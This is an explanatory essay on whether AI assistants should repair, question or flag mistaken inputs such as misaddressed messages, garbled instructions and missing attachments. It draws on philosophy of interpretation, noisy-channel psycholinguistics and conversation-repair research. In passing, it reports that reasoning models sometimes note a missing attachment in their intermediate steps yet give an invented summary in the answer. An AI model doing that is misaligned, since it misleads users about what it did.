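# When an AI assistant should flag an input as mistaken rather than interpret it charitably

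## Kinds of mistaken input and the replies open to an assistant

A mistaken input is a message, instruction or document that does not say what its sender meant, or that went to the wrong recipient. An AI assistant can work out a sensible reading and act on it, or tell the sender that something looks wrong. Developers and researchers disagree about when it should do each.

Three invented cases show the main kinds of mistake.

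A programmer has her team's chat open in one window and a coding assistant with access to her project in another. She types a lunch order, "two falafel wraps and a chicken one, no onions on the chicken", into the assistant's window by mistake. This is a misaddressed message, which is worded as she intended but was meant for someone else.

A garbled instruction is one damaged by a slip, such as a missing word, a wrong name or a bad paste. For example, a sales manager writes to an assistant that can send mail from his account: "The contract still has last year's prices in it, so do send it to the client until I've fixed them." He left out a "not". The mistake is evident from the sentence itself, because the old prices are a reason not to send the contract and "until" makes no sense with "do send", but many slips leave no such evidence in the text.

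A secretary asks for a summary of "the attached report", but nothing is attached. This is an incoherent document, which here means supplied material that contradicts itself, breaks off, or is missing even though the request refers to it. The sender may not have caused the problem. An upload can fail, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, notes that ChatGPT drops part of a conversation when it grows too long for the model, possibly without the user knowing.

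In all three cases the assistant could try charitable interpretation, which means reading an input in the way that makes it most sensible, true or useful. The assistant can easily restore the manager's missing "not" this way, but charity works less well for the lunch order. An assistant that looks for a coding task in every message might write a small ordering module with an option for onions. This would be over-interpretation, which means finding a definite meaning or task in an input that does not support one. Writing five fluent points about a report that never arrived would be another example.

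### What does not count as mistaken

Vague requests are closely related to mistaken ones, and much of the research on clarification concerns them. A vague request leaves something out, but the sender means what it does say. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a program that searches for sources and writes a long report from them. They compared the first and final wording of 203 queries that the researchers had reformulated after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final wording included information missing from the first. The first wording had left out the scope of the question in 45% of those cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. By this description, the first queries were incomplete rather than wrong.

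A rough test is to imagine what the sender would do on seeing the message again. Someone who asked "Who was the president?" (an example from Su and Cardie's 2026 paper, *Knowing but Not Showing*) would add a year. The sales manager would change his message, and the programmer would withdraw hers.

Some inputs could be either vague or mistaken. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a test of how chat models clarify requests over several turns, divides ambiguity into linguistic, intent, contextual, epistemic and interactional kinds, and its intent category includes both unclear and conflicting aims. An instruction with conflicting aims may be vague, or its sender may have mistyped half of it. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test built from flawed questions about images, puts vague and mistaken inputs into one scheme of four error types and twelve subtypes. Some subtypes are plain ambiguity,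 while others match the cases above: a missing image, two statements in the text that exclude each other, or a picture unrelated to the question, as when a user asks about a structure at the base of the skull and supplies a geometric diagram. None of the twelve covers a message meant for another reader.

Users often deliberately send an error message with no instruction, hoping for an explanation, or an image, hoping for a description. OpenAI tells its models to work out the intent in such cases. This habit serves those users well, but a message sent by mistake, such as the lunch order, can also come without an instruction, and an assistant with the same habit will tend to over-interpret it.

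A question with a false premise takes for granted something untrue or meaningless. The sender usually means the question as written but holds a mistaken belief. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, study an extreme form, questions that cannot have an answer. One asks for the cotangent of −540°, which does not exist. Another asks for the value of `(1).startswith("1")`, which applies a text operation to a number. A beginner might type that line because they misunderstand how the language works, but the same line could be a garbled instruction from a programmer who accidentally left out the quotation marks around the first 1.

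Some input is odd on purpose. A novelist may want a witness statement that contradicts itself, and a software tester fills forms with nonsense to see what breaks. Even the lunch order could be sample text for a food delivery app. The assistant often has little evidence for telling deliberate oddities from mistakes, because it sees the message and not the situation around it. OpenAI points out that when a developer has built a product on its models, the assistant cannot even know whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

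### The possible replies

An assistant that doesn't notice the mistake will follow the instruction as written, and the contract will go out with last year's prices. Once it notices, it can choose from five replies.

In silent repair, the assistant acts on a corrected reading without telling the sender. In disclosed repair, it also states the correction. It can instead ask a clarifying question, only raise a flag, or stay silent. A flag is a statement to the sender that the input looks mistaken, with or without an answer, so a disclosed repair always contains one. The sales manager's case shows how much the sender learns from each option.

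| Reply | What the assistant does with the contract | What the manager learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silent repair | Replies "Understood" and keeps the contract back | Nothing about his slip; he believes he wrote what he meant |
| Disclosed repair | Keeps it back and states that it read "do send" as "do not send" | That he slipped, and which reading the assistant acted on |
| Clarifying question | Waits, and asks whether he meant "do not send" | That his words were unclear, and where; the matter rests until he answers |
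| Flag without an answer | States that the instruction conflicts with the reason he gave, and stops | That there is a fault, which he must now put right himself |
| No reply | Does nothing and returns nothing | Nothing reliable, since silence could also mean a delay or a crash |

Of these replies, silent repair is the most comfortable for the sender if the assistant guesses right, but after a wrong guess the sender has no reason to look for the error. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents on ambiguous instructions, applies the label "silent failure" to an agent that assumes "clean up" means deleting every row with a missing value and writes its code accordingly. Li and colleagues are stricter and count a silent correction as a missed error even if it is what the user would have wanted.

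Taken together, three sources on OpenAI's Model Spec favour inferring what the sender wants and being open about the inference. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the edition of 29 October 2026, calls for models that go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand human intentions. That could be read as permission to correct mistakes silently, but *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage of the new edition that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), a German trade-press summary of the rules on using memory and other context, reports that the model should disclose its assumption or ask in unclear, sensitive or costly cases.

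Researchers disagree on how to grade disclosed repair. Li and colleagues give full marks to an answer that is correct under explicitly stated assumptions. *ClarEval* counts "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure, because the agent has invented a constraint instead of asking. Both gradings make sense for their tasks. A stated assumption is easy to check when it sits above a short answer, but much harder to check once a large piece of software depends on it. A model that behaves the same way on both tests can therefore look careful on one and careless on the other.

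A clarifying question is more informative when it names the suspected mistake. If the assistant asks "Did you mean *do not* send?", the manager can see what went wrong and answer in a word, whereas "Can you provide more details?" leaves him to find the mistake himself. *ClarEval* counts such generic questions as failures too. Answering a question also takes the sender an extra turn, and OpenAI asks its models to avoid unnecessary or trivial questions.

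When the report is missing, the assistant has fewer options because there is nothing to repair. It can say that no attachment arrived and ask for it in the same reply. Replies often combine functions like this. Su and Cardie let their categories overlap when they sort model output because one response may both answer a question and ask one.

A colleague who receives someone else's lunch order might stay silent. A chat assistant seldom has that option, because the user is waiting and the product displays whatever the model returns. The option matters more for an agent that watches a shared inbox or group channel, where most messages are for other people and commenting on each stray one would be a nuisance.

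### Noticing a fault and telling someone

A model can recognize that an input is faulty without reporting it. Recognition means that any part of the model's output shows it has detected the fault. Reporting means that the model tells the sender, or the program that reads its output, about the fault. The difference is easiest to see in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Users may see only a summary of those steps, or none of them. A model can write in these steps that the attachment is missing and still give five points for the board in its final answer. Li and colleagues found this pattern in reasoning models and call it a "consistency gap".

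An assistant that silently repairs a mistaken input also recognizes the mistake without reporting it, though this is less harmful. The manager's contract stays where it should, but like the secretary who received an invented summary, he doesn't learn that his request contained a mistake.

Other researchers look for signs of noticing outside the ordinary reply. Su and Cardie gave models the same question twice, once to answer and once to judge whether it was ambiguous. When asked to judge, the models, now old ones such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, often identified an ambiguity they had not flagged when answering. This is weaker evidence of recognition than a remark in the model's own reasoning, because asking whether a question is ambiguous suggests that it may be. Du and Hu found that a model's internal state distinguishes answerable questions from impossible ones before the model produces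 a word, and that this signal is nearly unrelated to the one behind trained refusals of harmful requests. They conclude that the failure is one of "routing", meaning that the information is present but does not reach the behaviour. Such a signal is not recognition as defined here, since it need not show in the output, but it suggests that models sometimes answer impossible questions even though their internal state reflects the problem.

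How an assistant should report a mistaken input also depends on whether a person or a program receives the output. Some developers feed the model's output straight into another program, which typically requires a precise format. A sentence about a missing attachment may then break the program or end up in a field that no person reads. The assistant therefore has to report the problem in a form the program can handle, such as an error value.

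An assistant can make two kinds of error. It misses a fault when it treats a faulty input as sound, and it raises a false alarm when it flags a sound input. An example of a false alarm is telling the programmer she has the wrong window when she did want the lunch order in her project as test data. An assistant can easily eliminate either error by making more of the other. If it flags every input, it misses no faults but raises a false alarm on every sound input. The detection score that Li and colleagues report covers only faulty inputs, so by itself it cannot distinguish a model that recognizes faults from one that flags inputs indiscriminately. A paired test can, because it includes a sound and a faulty version of each item and scores the model on both.

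The way developers train language models gives a general reason to expect missed faults. They first train a model to predict text, so it can continue any input, sensible or not. They then train it to give answers in conversation that people rate well. Su and Cardie suggest, without testing the idea, that this second stage teaches models not to express doubt when doing so earns no reward.

There are three rival views on what an assistant should do by default. The first is that it should interpret the input in the most sensible way and get on with the work, because senders mostly want the result and can live with an occasional wrong guess. The second is that it should flag the mistake, because only the sender knows what the message was supposed to say, and an unmentioned guess gives the sender no chance to correct it. The third is that the choice should depend on the stakes, so the assistant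 repairs the input when a wrong guess would do little harm and be easy to undo, and otherwise asks the sender first.

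## The case for interpreting charitably

Several philosophers have argued that charitable interpretation is part of understanding anyone, and psychologists have measured how often readers do it. If they are right, an assistant that interpreted every sentence literally would understand its users less well than one that corrected their slips.

### The principle of charity

The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in "Substances without Substrata" (1959), where he asked how to work out whom a speaker means by a name. A man called Charles says that "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused a certain Latin construction, and was married to Boadicea. Wilson's rule is to pick the individual who makes as many of these statements true as possible. Julius Caesar makes the first four true. Prasutagus, the British king who was Boadicea's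 husband, makes only the last one true. So Charles means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) cited Wilson's rule while discussing a linguist who has to translate an unknown language. If the linguist's draft translation had the speakers accepting a sentence of the form "p and not p", Quine would blame the translation. He thought we reason the same way about our own language. When an English speaker answers a question with "Yes and no", we assume the question has two senses, because otherwise he would be affirming and denying the same thing. Quine's reason was that the other person's "silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". An absurd message to an assistant could also be the result of a typing error.

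Donald Davidson made charity a condition of understanding anyone, beginning with "Radical Interpretation" (1973). In *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe the circular problem he faced. To find out what a sentence means, an interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes, but to find out what the speaker believes, the interpreter needs to know what the sentence means. Suppose a woman looks out at a wet street and says a sentence in a language you have never heard. You don't know what she believes or what her sentence means. If you knew she was expressing the belief that it is raining, you could guess the meaning, and if you knew the meaning, you could infer the belief.

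Davidson's solution was to hold belief constant. The interpreter assumes that most of what the speaker believes is true and that her beliefs fit together, then looks for meanings consistent with that assumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence. Charity in this sense has little to do with kindness. The philosopher Piers Rawling calls the name "a purposeful misnomer" because the assumption is one of the things that make interpretation possible.

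Davidson meant this to apply to speakers of familiar languages too, including, in the encyclopedia's example, people in line at the supermarket. The assistant restores the missing "not" in the sales manager's request because it assumes his wishes are consistent.

### What speakers can leave unsaid

Davidson's argument concerns what a speaker believes. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, added an assumption about what a speaker is trying to do. His cooperative principle is that people contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Under its maxims, speakers give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, do not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for, and are relevant and clear.

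Listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming that each remark has a point. In Grice's example, someone asks how a mutual friend is doing in his new job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison has no obvious connection to the question, so a listener who assumes it has a point will look for one, and may conclude that the friend is the sort of person who would be tempted by the money. An assistant relies on the same inference when it explains an error message that a user sent without an instruction.

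In Grice's account, a hearer looks for a hidden point because they assume the speaker was able to follow the maxims and chose those words. A mistaken input can violate that assumption. Grice compares irrelevance to handing someone a good book while they are mixing a cake. A person who does this on purpose may be joking. But if they picked up the book by mistake, there is no hidden point, and a hearer who keeps looking for one will invent it. The lunch order in the coding window is the same kind of mistake.

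Speakers also leave out background facts and rely on hearers to supply them. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, explained this by contrasting conversation with baseball. A batter who walks to first base after three bad pitches instead of the required four has broken the rules, and the count stays at three. But if somebody says "All Fred's children are asleep" to people who did not know that Fred had children, they start taking it for granted that he does. Lewis called this accommodation. When a remark needs a presupposition to be acceptable, the presupposition comes into existence, within limits and provided that nobody objects.

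Assistants would be tiresome if they didn't interpret charitably. A user might write "match the tone of my newsletter, which is chatty" without having mentioned the newsletter before, and she would be surprised if the assistant asked her to confirm that she has one.

But accommodation changes only what people take for granted. "Summarise the attached report" can lead everyone in a conversation to presuppose a report even if there is none. Another of Lewis's examples is more awkward for defenders of charity. In it, one person controls what another may do. If the person in charge says that a forbidden act is permissible, it becomes permissible, because the boundary of what is allowed moves to make the statement true. Now suppose that a company has told its assistant to keep a salary file private, and the head of personnel writes, "do share the salary file". By the rule of accommodation, the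 assistant now has permission, even if she accidentally left out a "not". Making the sentence acceptable and making the sender consistent are both charitable aims, but here they lead to opposite actions.

### Understanding the wrong word

In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986), Davidson turned to people who say the wrong thing. He starts with the radio writer Goodman Ace, whose sayings included "Familiarity breeds attempt" and "We're all cremated equal". These are malapropisms, which replace the right word with one that sounds like it. Hearers understand them easily because the standard reading is absurd or out of place, which alerts them to "trickery or error", and the similar sound then leads them to the intended word. Davidson thought the same ability might let people find a well-formed sentence in an incomplete or garbled one and correct slips of the tongue.

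Davidson described the process with two "theories", by which he meant ways of interpreting a speaker. The prior theory is how the hearer is prepared to interpret the speaker before she speaks, and the passing theory is how he does interpret her on this occasion. Mrs Malaprop, the Sheridan character after whom malapropisms are named, says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Her hearer's prior theory gives the words their dictionary meanings, but if he understands her, his passing theory gives them the meanings she intends. Communication requires only that the hearer's passing theory match the one the speaker intends him to use.

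In this account, nobody stops Mrs Malaprop to correct her. Davidson went further and held that who made a mistake, or whether anyone did, hardly matters for understanding. He once thought a magazine writer had misused the word "malaprop", then found that the mistake was his own, and noted that he had understood the writer perfectly well anyway. This is a strong philosophical defence of repairing mistakes silently, because if the sender's meaning got through, a correction adds nothing to the understanding between them.

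The defence works best for mistakes like Mrs Malaprop's, where the words as spoken make no sense in the situation. "Do share the salary file" is a sensible thing for a head of personnel to write, so nothing alerts the reader to a mistake. The hearer's knowledge of the speaker also matters. Davidson wrote that people arrive at passing theories by "wit, luck, and wisdom", with rough maxims and no strict rules, and that when we order coffee from a stranger we can do little better than expect standard usage. An assistant reading the first message of a conversation is often in a similar position, while one that has worked with the same person for months may have much more evidence of what that person means.

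### Comprehension over a noisy channel

Psycholinguists have given this kind of guesswork a mathematical form. They treat a sentence as a signal sent over a noisy channel, an idea from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* (2025) lists speech errors, background conversation in a café and lapses of attention among the sources of noise. The reader sees one sentence and has to infer which sentence the writer intended:

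P(intended | received) ∝ P(intended) × P(received | intended)

The term on the left is the probability that the writer intended a particular sentence, given the one received, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right, the prior, is how likely the reader thought the writer was to intend that sentence before seeing the input. The last term is how likely the intended sentence was to arrive as the one received, whether intact or damaged. To compare candidates, the reader multiplies the two terms on the right for each candidate, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. Quine's remark about silliness and bad translation is an informal version of the same comparison.

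Levy (2008), in *A noisy-channel model of rational human sentence comprehension under uncertain input*, used the formula to explain a comprehension error. Earlier experimenters had shown people the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and asked whether the man hunted the deer. Readers answered yes more often than when a comma followed "hunted", although neither version specifies what the man was hunting. Levy pointed out that the man does hunt the deer in a very similar sentence, "While the man hunted it the deer ran into the woods". In a computer model that allowed for such changes, readings of this kind appeared more often among the hundred most probable analyses when the comma was absent. He concluded that a reader's expectations can override even fully grammatical input.

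Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi tested the account on people in a 2013 online survey. They reversed the roles in ordinary sentences to produce "The ball kicked the girl" and "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Then they asked a question to find out which meaning the reader had settled on, such as whether the daughter had received anything. A reader who answered yes had mentally put back a missing "to". Gibson's MIT lecture slides, *Language processing over a noisy channel*, give the share of answers that followed the literal wording.

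| What the reader saw | Literal readings |
|---|---|
| Implausible sentence two edits away from a sensible one | 93.4% |
| Implausible sentence one edit away | 56.1% |
| One edit away, with a word apparently added | 66.1% |
| One edit away, with a word apparently missing | 46.0% |
| One edit away, among other sentences with many errors | 42.7% |
| One edit away, among many more implausible sentences | 72.6% |

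Readers readily repaired a sentence when one small change would make it sensible, but rarely when it needed two. They were more likely to suspect that a word was missing than that one had been added, which is reasonable if writers are more prone to leave words out than to insert extra ones.

Readers also adjusted to the other sentences they saw. In one version of the experiment, half of the 60 filler sentences contained an error, such as a missing function word or two words in the wrong order, and readers trusted the wording less. In another, the share of implausible sentences rose from one in eight to five in sixteen, and readers trusted the wording more, apparently because they had come to expect odd content. An assistant could reasonably do the same, reading more loosely when a user types hastily and more literally when a novelist has already sent several pages about talking furniture.

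*Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy-Channel Inference* (2025) describes a disagreement among researchers about what causes the non-literal readings. Some blame errors in working out a sentence's meaning from its form, while others think readers understand the sentence correctly but make mistakes when they answer the question. If either group is right, some of what looks like rational repair is error, and an assistant has no reason to copy it.

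Language models show a similar mixture. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), an early version of ChatGPT, like people, reinterpreted implausible sentences more often when a word seemed to be missing than when one seemed to have been added. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) gave models, including the now old GPT-4o, a simultaneous second task. Under that load, they more often denied that implausible sentences had their literal meaning. The second task changed neither the sentences nor the odds that they contained a slip, so it is hard to call this charity. A model can reach the sensible reading by weighing the alternatives or by skimming, and its answer is the same either way.

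### Two calculations

Suppose a user makes a plain typo and writes "Summarise the reprot in one page." Assume that the intended word in that position has a 5% chance of being "report" and a 0.1% chance of being "reprint". Assume also that a writer swaps the two letters in "report" once in a thousand times, and makes the two errors needed to turn "reprint" into "reprot" once in a million. Multiplying gives 0.00005 for "report" and 0.000000001 for "reprint", so "report" is 50,000 times as probable. The literal reading is also very unlikely, since almost nobody means to write "reprot". An assistant that stopped to ask which word the user meant would be a nuisance.

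The head of personnel's message is harder. Suppose the earlier conversation was all about confidentiality, so that before reading her message the assistant would have put the chance that she intended "do not share the salary file" at 0.98 and "do share" at 0.02. Suppose also that she drops a "not" one time in a hundred. If she meant "do share", she would almost certainly have typed that.

- "Do not share": 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098
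- "Do share": 0.02 × 1 = 0.02

The probability that she meant "do not share" is 0.0098 divided by 0.0298, or about 0.33. Before reading the message, the assistant expected "do not share" by 49 to 1. After reading it, the assistant should consider the literal reading about twice as likely as the other, because people mostly type what they mean, and this outweighs even a strong expectation.

An assistant therefore can't decide what to do by charity alone. It would be wrong two times in three if it silently restored the "not", but following the instruction as written would publish everyone's salary against her wishes the other third of the time.

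The answer also depends on how often this sender drops words, which the assistant can seldom know. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) treats dropping one short word as a common error, so the channel favours the literal reading only slightly. If she dropped a "not" one time in ten, the probability that she meant "do not share" would be about 0.83. At one time in a thousand, it would be about 0.05. To be 95% sure of the repair at the original rate of one in a hundred, the assistant would have needed a prior of about 0.9995, which a few earlier messages are unlikely to justify.

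The result is different for the sales manager's contract because the rest of his sentence reveals the mistake. If the chance that he meant the sentence as typed was one in 10,000, and the rate of dropped words is the same one in a hundred, the probability that he meant "do not send" is about 0.99.

### The practical case

Supporters of charity can add that most everyday slips resemble "reprot" rather than the missing "not". In Dizikes's *Decoding 'noisy' language in daily life*, an MIT news report on the 2013 experiments, Levy says that we are always correcting errors as we comprehend language, and "most of the time we don't even notice it". Otherwise, he adds, we would get messed up every time anybody made a mistake.

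A reply that dwells on an obvious typo wastes the user's time, because it gives her nothing to decide, and it can also briefly confuse her. Grice noted that excess information may raise side issues, and that hearers may be misled into thinking there was some particular point in giving it. A user who reads "I have taken 'reprot' to mean 'report'" may wonder for a moment whether there was another file.

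In ordinary chat, users can often tell from the answer how the assistant read their question. Someone who asks for a recipe with "flower" and gets one with flour can see the correction, and if she did want edible flowers, she can say so in her next message. This is a good reason to allow silent corrections when the sender will see the result and can judge it. That reason doesn't apply to the salary file, because if the assistant declines to share it without saying so, the head of personnel may not find out until somebody asks where it is.

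OpenAI also leans towards charity. Its rule is that models should "assume best intentions", but assuming that someone means well does not settle which words they meant to type.

### What charity does not license

The philosophers' principle covers less than its name suggests when people apply it to assistants. It concerns a speaker's beliefs as a whole, and a person whose beliefs are mostly true can still say something false. In Wilson's example, choosing the interpretation that makes the rest of what Charles says true leaves him with a false belief about Boadicea. Quine also allowed that a linguist might accept "All rabbits are men reincarnate" as the translation of a sentence that a whole community firmly held, but only if avoiding that translation required much more complicated assumptions.

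Someone who asks for the cotangent of −540° may be a sensible person with a gap in their trigonometry. An assistant that supplies a number because it assumes the question must have an answer treats the question as sound at the user's expense. The charitable reading of the user is that they want to know the truth about cotangents, so the helpful answer is that the cotangent of −540° is undefined.

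Interpreting charitably can also lead to the conclusion that the sender made a mistake. Davidson's hearer realises that the standard meaning cannot be the intended one before he finds the right word, and the sales manager's assistant reasons in the same way. In the terms used for models, both have recognised a fault. Davidson's argument and the noisy-channel formula explain only how a hearer arrives at a meaning, so neither determines whether to mention the fault. A defender of silent repair must also assume that the sender loses nothing by not knowing about it. That is plausible for "reprot" and for Mrs Malaprop, but much less so for a manager who may forward the same faulty instruction to a colleague that afternoon.

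The formula can only rank the readings that the reader has thought to include. So far, these have all been things the sender might have wanted to tell this particular reader. To interpret the lunch order correctly, the assistant also has to consider that the message was not meant for it at all. Otherwise, it will always conclude that a request for two falafel wraps and a chicken one is most likely some kind of coding task.

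## The case for saying that something looks wrong

The programmer's lunch order shows how wrong an assistant can be when it has not considered the true explanation.

Suppose the assistant considers two readings, both of them tasks. She may want code that takes food orders, or the text saved as sample data. The noisy-channel formula gives each reading a weight. Say that one message in 10,000 asks for food-ordering code, and that one in ten of those requests consists only of an order like hers. The weight of that reading is the product of the two, 0.00001. Suppose the sample-data reading has a tenth of that weight, 0.000001.

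A third reading is that she typed into the wrong chat. If one message in 1,000 is misdirected, and one in 100 of those is a lunch order like this, that reading's weight is again 0.00001.

| Reading | Weight | Probability with two readings | Probability with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants code that takes orders | 0.00001 | 91% | 48% |
| She wants the text saved as sample data | 0.000001 | 9% | 5% |
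| She sent it to the wrong chat | 0.00001 | Not considered | 48% |

An assistant that considered only the two task readings would be 91% sure that she wanted code and would start writing it. If it also considered the third reading, that she sent the message by mistake, it would think this at least as likely as a request for code.

The 91% is misleading because it compares the two task readings only with each other, and both fit the message poorly. An assistant could check for a poor fit by asking whether the message, even under the best reading, is much more surprising than the requests the assistant usually gets. This check is rough because any long, specific message is improbable word for word, so the assistant has to compare it with messages of similar length.

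Context can settle the question either way. For a food delivery app, the weight for ordering code might be a hundred times higher, which lowers the chance of a stray message to about 1%. For payroll software, the weight might be ten times lower, which raises the chance to 83%.

### Whether the speaker is addressing you

Davidson and Grice both assume a coherent speaker who is talking to the hearer. The programmer is coherent, but she was writing to her colleagues. The head of personnel was writing to the assistant, but if she dropped a "not", she didn't write what she meant. A report that breaks off halfway may not be anyone's finished remark. An interpreter who takes the assumption for granted will have trouble discovering that it is false, because every sensible reading he finds seems to confirm it.

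People do not take for granted that a remark is meant for them. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes the effort of getting another person to notice a message and accept that he or she is the one addressed. This takes little effort face to face, because a speaker can catch someone's eye. It takes more by email, where an address may contain a typo. A chat window passes on whatever anyone types into it, so the arrival of a message is weak evidence that the sender meant it for the assistant.

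When people are unsure whether a speaker means them, they ask. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977), a study of how people deal with trouble in everyday talk, gives examples. Loren asks whether somebody will pass the paperbacks, and Cathy replies, "Is that somebody me?" Louise asks, "D'you go to therapy", and after more than a second Dan says, "Do I?" Both listeners check with the speaker instead of looking for a reading in which the remark was meant for them. Some professions go further and require people who receive a misdirected document to tell the sender.

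### Establishing that the message got through

Davidson held that communication succeeds when the hearer interprets the speaker as the speaker intends. Clark and Brennan add that both people must also believe the hearer has understood well enough for their current purposes. They call the process of reaching this shared belief "grounding".

In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says, "have a car?", he says, "Yeah", and she answers, "No". On their account, Alan had only presented his question when he finished the sentence, and he succeeded in asking it once Barbara gave him evidence that she understood. That evidence can be a nod, an "uh huh" or a fitting reply.

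If an assistant silently corrects a mistake, the sender may not be able to tell how it read the message. If it answers the sales manager's instruction about the contract with "Understood", he can't tell which reading it chose. "I'll hold the contract back until you've fixed the prices" would let him check, and it doesn't mention his typing.

People want stronger evidence when context can't help them guess the words. Clark and Brennan cite a study of calls to British directory enquiries in which customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. In another of their transcripts, a caller gives his address as 49 Skipton Place, the listener repeats "Forty-one", and the caller corrects him. Both addresses are plausible, so the listener could not have noticed the mistake from context. The head of personnel's message about the salary file has the same problem.

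How much evidence people want also depends on what they are doing. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan describes two people meeting at a restaurant. They need less evidence if one of them will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters whether the other is on time.

### Letting the sender make the correction

Schegloff and colleagues use the word "repair" for any attempt to fix a problem in speaking, hearing or understanding. They found that speakers mostly repair their own remarks, and that the order of turns helps them do so. A speaker can fix a problem while still talking, or in the short pause afterwards. The listener gets the next chance, and the speaker gets another after hearing the reply. Listeners rarely interrupt to point out a problem, and they often wait a little after the speaker has finished, which gives the speaker extra time to notice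 it.

When listeners do step in, they usually point to the problem and leave the correction to the speaker, even when they clearly know the answer. In one recording, Ken says he likes "that waiter over there". Al replies only, "Wait-er?", and Ken says, "Waitress, sorry." In another, a boy playing tag counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". The other children query the "eleven" until he says "seven" himself.

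Clark and Brennan attribute the habit to the total work involved. A listener who supplies the correction needs an extra turn and still has to get the speaker's agreement.

The listener's correction may also be wrong. In one exchange that Schegloff and colleagues reproduce, a speaker identified only as A mentions a cousin who teaches at Columbia. The listener asks, "You mean Manhattan?", apparently thinking of the university in New York. A says no, and was talking about a big university in a place called Columbia. The listener's guess was good and would usually have been right. If the listener had kept it private, they would have gone on talking about different universities.

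A user can reread a message before sending it, so she has usually already missed any slip that arrives. The assistant then starts work at once, which leaves her no time to catch it. In conversation, she would get another chance when the reply revealed a misunderstanding. But if the assistant's next step is to email the client, she gets that chance only after the email has gone.

Adults rarely correct each other outright. They tend to soften a correction with "I think" or phrase it as a question beginning "You mean". Schegloff and colleagues thought outright correction was more common from parents to children, and perhaps towards anyone still learning to do something. An assistant that announces "Your instruction contains an error" therefore talks to the sales manager as if he were a pupil. It can avoid this by asking a question that names the suspected slip.

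### How often people stop to check

Listeners often query what they have just heard. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) recorded informal conversation among families and friends in 12 languages from 8 language families, including Mandarin, Icelandic and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they counted 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled a problem for the speaker to fix, about one every 1.4 minutes. When they excluded repeated attempts at the same problem, 95% of the cases came within 4.13 minutes of the previous one.

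In every language, most of these queries took one of three forms. "Huh?" is an open query, which doesn't specify the problem. "Who?" asks about one part of the remark, and "She had a boy?" offers an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. People tended to use the most specific form they could, even though they could always have said "Huh?" and left the work to the speaker. The researchers estimated that a query had a 39% chance of being open in ordinary conditions and a 78% chance when noise had covered the remark.

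The specific queries required the listener to say a little more but saved the speaker from repeating everything. On average, the query and answer together were about as long as the remark they repaired.

The frequency does not apply to AI assistants, since many of these problems were ones of hearing, which typed text avoids. Asking may also cause a longer delay, because a friend across the table answers "She had a boy?" in a second, while a user who has given an agent a long job may have left her desk. But the figures are still evidence against the idea that a competent listener seldom needs to ask, since even people who know each other well and can see each other's faces check every minute or two.

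### Mistakes that cooperative readers miss

People also miss mistakes that they have the knowledge to catch. In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many answered "two", although they knew that Noah took the animals. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Büttner's thesis *Moses and the Ark* (2002) puts the rate of such answers in Erickson and Mattson's first experiment at 52.3%, though the experiment used only four faulty questions. The rate was 26.5% when Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements for people to verify.

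*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit that tested an explanation a defender of charity might offer for these answers. On this explanation, people notice the wrong name but silently repair it, politely answering the question they think the experimenter meant. Some people had to answer the gist of each question and ignore any wrong names, while others had to watch for them. If people normally notice the wrong name and choose to overlook it, watching for it should be the easier task. Instead, people were slower at it and made more errors.

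Reder and Kusbit also ruled out two simpler explanations, that people skipped over the wrong name or that they couldn't recall the facts. If anything, people spent longer reading the wrong name when they missed the error than when they caught it. Studying the facts beforehand made them better at answering the questions, but no better at catching the wrong names.

Kamas and colleagues conclude that readers compare a question with what they remember and accept a partial match. Readers accept Moses in place of Noah because both are biblical figures, but they would not accept Richard Nixon. The same tolerance presumably helps people read "reprot" as "report" without effort.

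The Moses illusion is a more serious problem for charitable reading than politeness would be, because people who fall for it don't know there is a mistake to report. A reader who silently repairs a mistake has at least recognised it and could decide to mention it.

Warnings and extra time only somewhat help people notice faulty questions. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) gave 100 Americans 20 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong name or word. They told participants that some questions were impossible and included "This question can't be answered in this form" among the choices. Participants first answered within five seconds while memorising a pattern of crosses, then answered again with no time limit. They caught 20.4% of the faulty questions on the first attempt and 35.9% on the second. Their final answers to the sound questions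 were right 92% of the time, so ignorance of the facts explains little of their failure to catch the faulty ones.

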